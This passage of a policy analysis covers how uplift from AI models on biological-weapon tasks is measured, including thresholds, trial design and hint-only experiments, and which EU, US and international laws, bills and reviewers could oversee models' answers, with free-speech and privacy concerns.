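For novices, the second reading fits the published laboratory results better. The trend gives more support to the first, because the clearest failure in the transcripts was bad advice, and the advice has improved. Neither reading has been tested well on people who already have some training. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls the laboratory evidence mixed and suggests that uplift may depend on what users already know. An expert in a neighbouring field, for example, can supply the skill and often the laboratory, so they may need only a hint from a model to fill a gap in their knowledge.

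### When a gain counts as crossing a threshold

Developers can't wait for this argument to end before they release models, so they need a rule for deciding when uplift is serious. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, propose one that researchers set before collecting data. They tried it on an unreleased model with 527 non-experts who had some education in a relevant science. The participants wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, about 140 of them in biology. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones a model had helped with.

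The study distinguishes two kinds of help. "Generative uplift" is how much better people do when writing a plan from scratch with a model than other people do with public tools. "Revisionist uplift" is how much people improve a plan they have already written when they revise it with a model on a second day.

Under the framework, uplift is "material" only if a score rises by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of its scale. For an estimated chance of success, that means ten percentage points. Both kinds of uplift have to pass. Before declaring that a model has crossed the overall threshold, evaluators must also find that:

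- experts rate at least 10% of the sampled conversations as equal to expert teaching
- more than 70% of the model-assisted plans involved technical instruction from the model
- the plans' estimated chances of success exceed a level based on past real-world attempts

In biology, the model passed the first two of these tests, with 19% and 96%, but failed the third and showed no material uplift. Only the radiological plans crossed every threshold. Amazon changed the model and retested it before wider release. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' predictions.

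Revisionist uplift is this framework's closest measure of partial guidance, because the user already has a plan and the model helps to fix it. However, the rule does not count revisionist uplift by itself, so a model that was useless for writing plans but excellent at correcting them would not show material uplift. This could matter in practice, since Gupta and colleagues found that the two kinds of uplift moved in opposite directions in at least one field.

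The measure of revisionist uplift is also flawed because nobody revised a plan without the model. Any improvement could come partly from having a second day to think. That would exaggerate the model's contribution, which makes the negative result in biology slightly more convincing.

The test for instruction also does not distinguish a hint from a procedure. It checks whether a reply contains both an instructional word, such as "steps", and a technical word. A complete protocol and a single sentence of advice could both count as instruction, while a useful hint in plain language might not.

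### An experiment on hints alone

Nearly all of these studies compare a model with no model. The participants could ask for a full procedure, an explanation or a hint, and the results lump all three together. To isolate the hints, researchers could randomly assign people to four groups and give them all the same harmless laboratory task:

| | No hints | Hints from a model |
|---|---|---|
| **No procedure supplied** | Internet only | Internet and hints |
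| **Procedure supplied** | Internet and procedure | Internet, procedure and hints |

The top row would show how hints affect someone who has no instructions, and the bottom row how they affect someone who has found instructions elsewhere. A fifth group with an unrestricted model would show how much of the total uplift the hints account for.

Keeping procedures out of the hints would be the hard part, because a series of small suggestions can together form a procedure. Reviewers could combine everything each participant received and check whether another novice could follow it as a protocol. The hints would also need grading for accuracy, since the 2025 transcripts show how much a wrong hint can hinder a participant.

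Romero-Severson and colleagues sensibly advise choosing a task that is safe even when it goes wrong, hard enough that few people succeed unaided, and divided into separate segments so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. They doubt that uplift studies can ever be large enough for conventional statistics, and would prefer detailed observation of how people use the models. Their doubt is understandable, because the four groups would need about 580 people in all, nearly four times as many as the 2025 trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 30%. Dividing the task into segments would reduce that number, because each person would provide several results.

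The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, which thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. METR wants trials about every six months, and wants researchers to start piloting studies of experts now. Studies of experts will be harder to arrange, but an experiment on hints should include at least some people with laboratory training. Even among the 2025 novices, success was concentrated. Almost 7% of the internet group both assembled DNA and produced the virus, compared with the 2% or so expected if success at the two tasks had been unrelated (0.18 × 0.12). The numbers are small, but they suggest that a few capable people did well throughout, and an average over all novices could hide how much a good hint helps those few.

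## Which laws could reach a model's answers

Better trials might show that hints give people real capability, but someone would still need the authority to check the hints. No law in the United States or the European Union appears to require anyone to review a model's individual answers about biology. The closest laws and bills deal with the risk of the whole model, the content of the information, or the harm that follows.

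### Europe regulates the model

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model carries this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights does not remove these duties.

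A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Its signatories must assess risks that include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. For biology, a developer has to consider whether its model significantly lowers the barriers for people who want to do harm, or increases the damage they could do. The developer then reports on the model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. Providers that don't sign can comply in other ways, but GovAI notes that the European Commission draws on the Code when judging those alternatives.

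All of these duties concern the model's risks and safeguards. A developer might have to show that its model won't help someone build a biological weapon, but it doesn't have to review or justify what the model told the student with low results. The AI Office could investigate how a model handles ambiguous requests, because the Act allows it to demand documents and run its own tests. It could put several hundred ambiguous questions to a model and grade the answers, which would show how the model tends to behave but not what it has told any particular user.

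GovAI finds three weaknesses in this system, all stemming from providers' discretion. First, providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so regulators can't easily compare their results. The published uplift studies are also hard to compare, because AISI reported an odds ratio, Hong and colleagues a ratio of success rates, and Gupta and colleagues a change on a scoring scale. Second, evaluations cover trusted-access programmes less consistently. Third, the AI Office can see little of how providers monitor, escalate and respond to biological risks, before or after release.

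Poor visibility after release matters most for ambiguous requests, because a developer may learn how often people make them only from real use. GovAI wants providers to set up monitoring and incident reporting, measure how well their safeguards withstand misuse, report uplift in a standard format, and name in advance what they will do when a model crosses a capability threshold. Some of its nine recommendations depend on the AI Office issuing guidance or revising the Code. Incident reports would still miss a lot of directional guidance. A dangerous hint causes no incident if nobody follows it, and if somebody follows it two years later, investigators may never trace the incident back to the hint.

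### American export law and the content of an answer

US export controls apply to information as well as goods, and Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that they already cover some of what AI models write. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control technical data for military equipment. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) control technology with both civilian and military uses, including technology for producing certain pathogens and toxins. Both define controlled information by what it enables people to do, regardless of whether a person or a machine produced it.

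Working with an expert on the ITAR, the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions about several categories of military equipment. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. Just Security acknowledges that this shows only that models can produce such information. Nobody tested the answers by building anything, and the institute has not disclosed the categories, so the result can't be applied directly to biology.

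A Just Security article argues that if a model's answer is an export, the exporter is probably the company that runs the model, because the company decides who can use it and with what safeguards. Civil liability is strict, so the company could be liable even if a user had tricked its model. When the article appeared, neither the State Department, which runs the ITAR, nor the Commerce Department, which runs the EAR, had confirmed this argument or issued authoritative guidance on AI outputs. Companies therefore had no official answer on who the exporter is or how good their safeguards must be.

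Both sets of rules exclude published information, which might seem to exempt most answers because models learn largely from public text. Just Security gives three reasons why it doesn't:

- A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published.
- The ITAR recognise only certain channels of publication, such as bookshops, libraries and university research, although the EAR also accept unrestricted public websites.
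- A reply to one user is not itself a publication.

The argument about combining facts fits directional guidance well. Even if every fact behind a hint is public, the judgement about what to try next may not be.

An ambiguous answer is very hard to classify under these rules. If the model advises the student to change one condition of the experiment, whether the EAR control that advice could depend on which organism the student is growing, whether the advice is specific to producing that organism, and whether it is already published. It also depends on the student's nationality and location. The same information might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada but be off limits to a Russian in Russia, and sharing it with a foreign student inside the United States can count as a "deemed export". Experts may spend hours on one such decision, but the model has only seconds, and the user can lie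 about the relevant facts.

Even a perfect classification would serve a different purpose from biosecurity review, because export law mainly regulates where information goes. Answering an American's question in the United States is not an export, even if that person intends harm, but answering an honest doctoral student from abroad could fall under the rules.

Just Security argues that regulators should be strict about the most sensitive technology, be more flexible elsewhere, and consider whether foreign models offer the same information. This seems sensible, because a company required to prevent every violation would have to block whole fields of science.

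When the Commerce Department used export law against AI models, it restricted access to the models, not individual answers. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic disabled both models because it could not reliably screen users by nationality (Hoefer, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, 2026). Members of Congress then asked what standards and evidence the department had relied on, according to Rep. Liccardo's office. Fable 5 was back in public use by August. The episode shows that a regulator can act quickly with existing powers, but that those powers are too broad to separate a dangerous answer from millions of harmless ones.

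### What Congress and the states have proposed

Ten days before that order, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary government review of leading models before release. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's later actions have turned this into licensing in practice, although Executive Order 14409 disclaims any mandatory scheme. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Gillibrand's office, summarises an August letter in which five Democratic senators complained of unclear standards. The senators wanted Congress to put the review process into law.

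Members of Congress have since produced three serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws. The current Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

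**The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, has the clearest route to information about a model in use. It relies on private "independent verification organisations" licensed by the government. In the July version, since revised, the largest developers would have to give a verifier access to unredacted materials, records and assessments "at any time", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding. "Records" might include samples of users' conversations, but the summary does not mention them.

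The July definition of catastrophic risk in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is narrow. It requires a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In biology, the model must provide help with a weapon that is "not publicly available". The definition also excludes output that people can find in "a substantially similar form" somewhere other than a foundation model. A paragraph copied from a textbook would clearly be excluded, but a hint that singles out one useful fact from a thousand papers might not be. Lawyers could dispute which version of the information to compare. The bill also covers only models designed for general use, which seems to exclude specialised models that design proteins or genomes.

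**The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system in which independent verifiers do the testing, as they would under the FRONTIER Act. A regulator could presumably make approval depend on how a model handles ambiguous biology questions. But a licence takes effect at release, and developers change their safeguards afterwards, as Marshall and colleagues found when they retested Gemini 3.1 Pro.

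**The SAFE AI Act** is still a discussion draft, and the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the company or anyone else uses them. Models would have to meet government safety standards. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, also lists incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. Evaluators inside a company would be well placed to study real conversations, but the draft would mainly have them test models before deployment. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, but advice that a person chooses to follow is not obviously an action by the model.

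None of the three bills would have anyone approve individual answers. At most, a regulator or verifier could learn about a deployed model's outputs from records and incident reports, and respond by restricting the whole model.

California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws with similar aims, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as law enforcement or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. Like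 the July version of the FRONTIER Act, SB 53 excludes output that resembles public information. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California carries out the law will also affect other governments. However, because the law's duties concern catastrophic risk, they would rarely apply to a single troubleshooting tip.

### Guidance outside the United States and Europe

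The World Health Organization published its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* in September 2022. The framework covers laboratory safety, laboratory security and dual-use research. It divides responsibility among governments, institutions, funders, publishers and scientists, and offers them principles, checklists and worked scenarios. Unlike the US research policy, it applies regardless of who funds the work, so a university in a country with no dual-use law could use it to decide how students should handle risky advice from a model. But it is voluntary, and it contains no instructions on chatbots because it came out about two months before ChatGPT.

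The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021 set out ten principles for scientists' codes of conduct. One is to take care in sharing findings. A supervisor who follows the guidelines should consider how an idea could be misused, whether it came from a colleague or a model. The Biological Weapons Convention binds the countries that have joined it and forbids them to help anyone acquire biological weapons, but it has no inspectors and was written in the 1970s for governments.

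China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in 2025, lists the risk that AI could spread knowledge about biological and other weapons, but it too is only guidance. The framework could be important because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, which a US developer's screening can't cover.

### Who would be the best reviewer

No possible reviewer has access to the conversations, knowledge of biology, independence and speed all at once.

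| Reviewer | Access to logs | Expertise | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Direct, for its own models | Strong in AI, and can hire biologists | Weak, because it sells the product | Seconds, if automated |
| University committee | None, unless the user or developer shares them | Strong on the projects it reviews | Partial, because the university wants grants | Days to months |
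| Regulator | Only with legal authority | Uneven, but can draw on government laboratories | Strong towards companies, weaker towards politicians | Usually months, faster in an emergency |
| Independent verifier | By contract or under a law | Can specialise | Depends on who pays | Periodic or continuous |

Only the developer can act before the user reads the answer, so anyone else would have to review the developer's rules and a sample of the model's answers.

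Advocates disagree about whether that outside reviewer should be public or private. The Foundation for American Innovation favours licensed verifiers because they could draw on the industry's specialists and compete with one another. It would have the Commerce Department step in only for imminent catastrophic risks. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article about an earlier draft bill, argues that the government shouldn't simply run the tests itself, because the tests don't exist yet. The lack of tests is a reason to let several organisations develop them, but it's also a problem for private verifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticises OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules because its severe-risk evaluations and outside audits rely on methods that nobody has developed.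 Even with full access to the logs, a verifier would need an agreed way to decide whether a hint was dangerous.

Private verifiers may also hesitate to criticise a customer. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July bill, only about five companies would be large enough to need a verifier. A verifier that upset one of them might lose a fifth of its possible customers. The bill includes conflict-of-interest rules to prevent this, and the government could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence. GAO would also report on the market every year. These protections would help, but having a regulator assign verifiers would help more, because a company couldn't then choose a lenient one.

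The White House has acted before Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Auditors could be especially useful if they read a random sample of biology conversations, since nobody outside the companies knows how common ambiguous or dangerous questions are. An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own safety policy would not learn how common these questions are.

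University committees are the weakest candidates for reviewing answers in general, but they are the only ones that can compare a laboratory's questions with its approved plan and talk to the scientist. If a developer's system flags a series of questions from a verified laboratory, the committee could quickly clear up a case that would otherwise remain ambiguous. The laboratory would have to agree in advance that the developer may share the questions.

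### Free expression and privacy

Civil libertarians can object that a law about a model's answers lets the government decide what people may learn. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although its author had used unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. A rule against dangerous hints would raise the same problem far more often, usually without public notice. A developer facing large fines would have good reason to refuse any request close to what the rule prohibits, and a student who was refused would be unlikely to sue.

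American courts have not settled whether a model's output counts as protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. This uncertainty doesn't remove the concern about censorship, because users have their own interest in receiving information, whatever the status of the machine that produces it. Laws can reduce the danger of censorship by requiring testing, safeguards and reports instead of banning particular statements, and the EU's rules and all three US bills mostly do this. But a regulator that punished companies only for unsafe answers would still encourage over-refusal. Requiring developers to report over-refusals as well as unsafe answers would make this problem easier to see.

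US law directly punishes some sharing of information. It is a federal crime to distribute instructions for a weapon of mass destruction intending that they be used for a violent crime, or to give them to a person known to intend that use. The requirement of intent or knowledge protects teachers, journalists and scientists. It also means that the law will rarely apply to an ambiguous request, because the model's developer does not know what the user plans to do.

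The privacy objection is strongest against reviewing logs. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, their unpublished research and their employers. If dangerous questions are rare, nearly everyone a screen flags will be innocent. A government with permanent access to their conversations could also use that access for other purposes.

Supporters of review can reply that most of the useful work doesn't require users' names. An auditor can estimate how often a model gives dangerous hints by reading anonymised samples, and only a serious case would justify identifying someone, preferably with a court's approval. A court has already ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations, without identifying details, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers.

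Removing names protects users less well in biology, where a question about a rare organism may have come from one of only a few laboratories. Auditors could instead read the conversations inside a secure system and take out only their own counts and findings, much as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for sensitive viral data. The developer would still hold the original conversations, so users would also need a limit on how long it could keep them.
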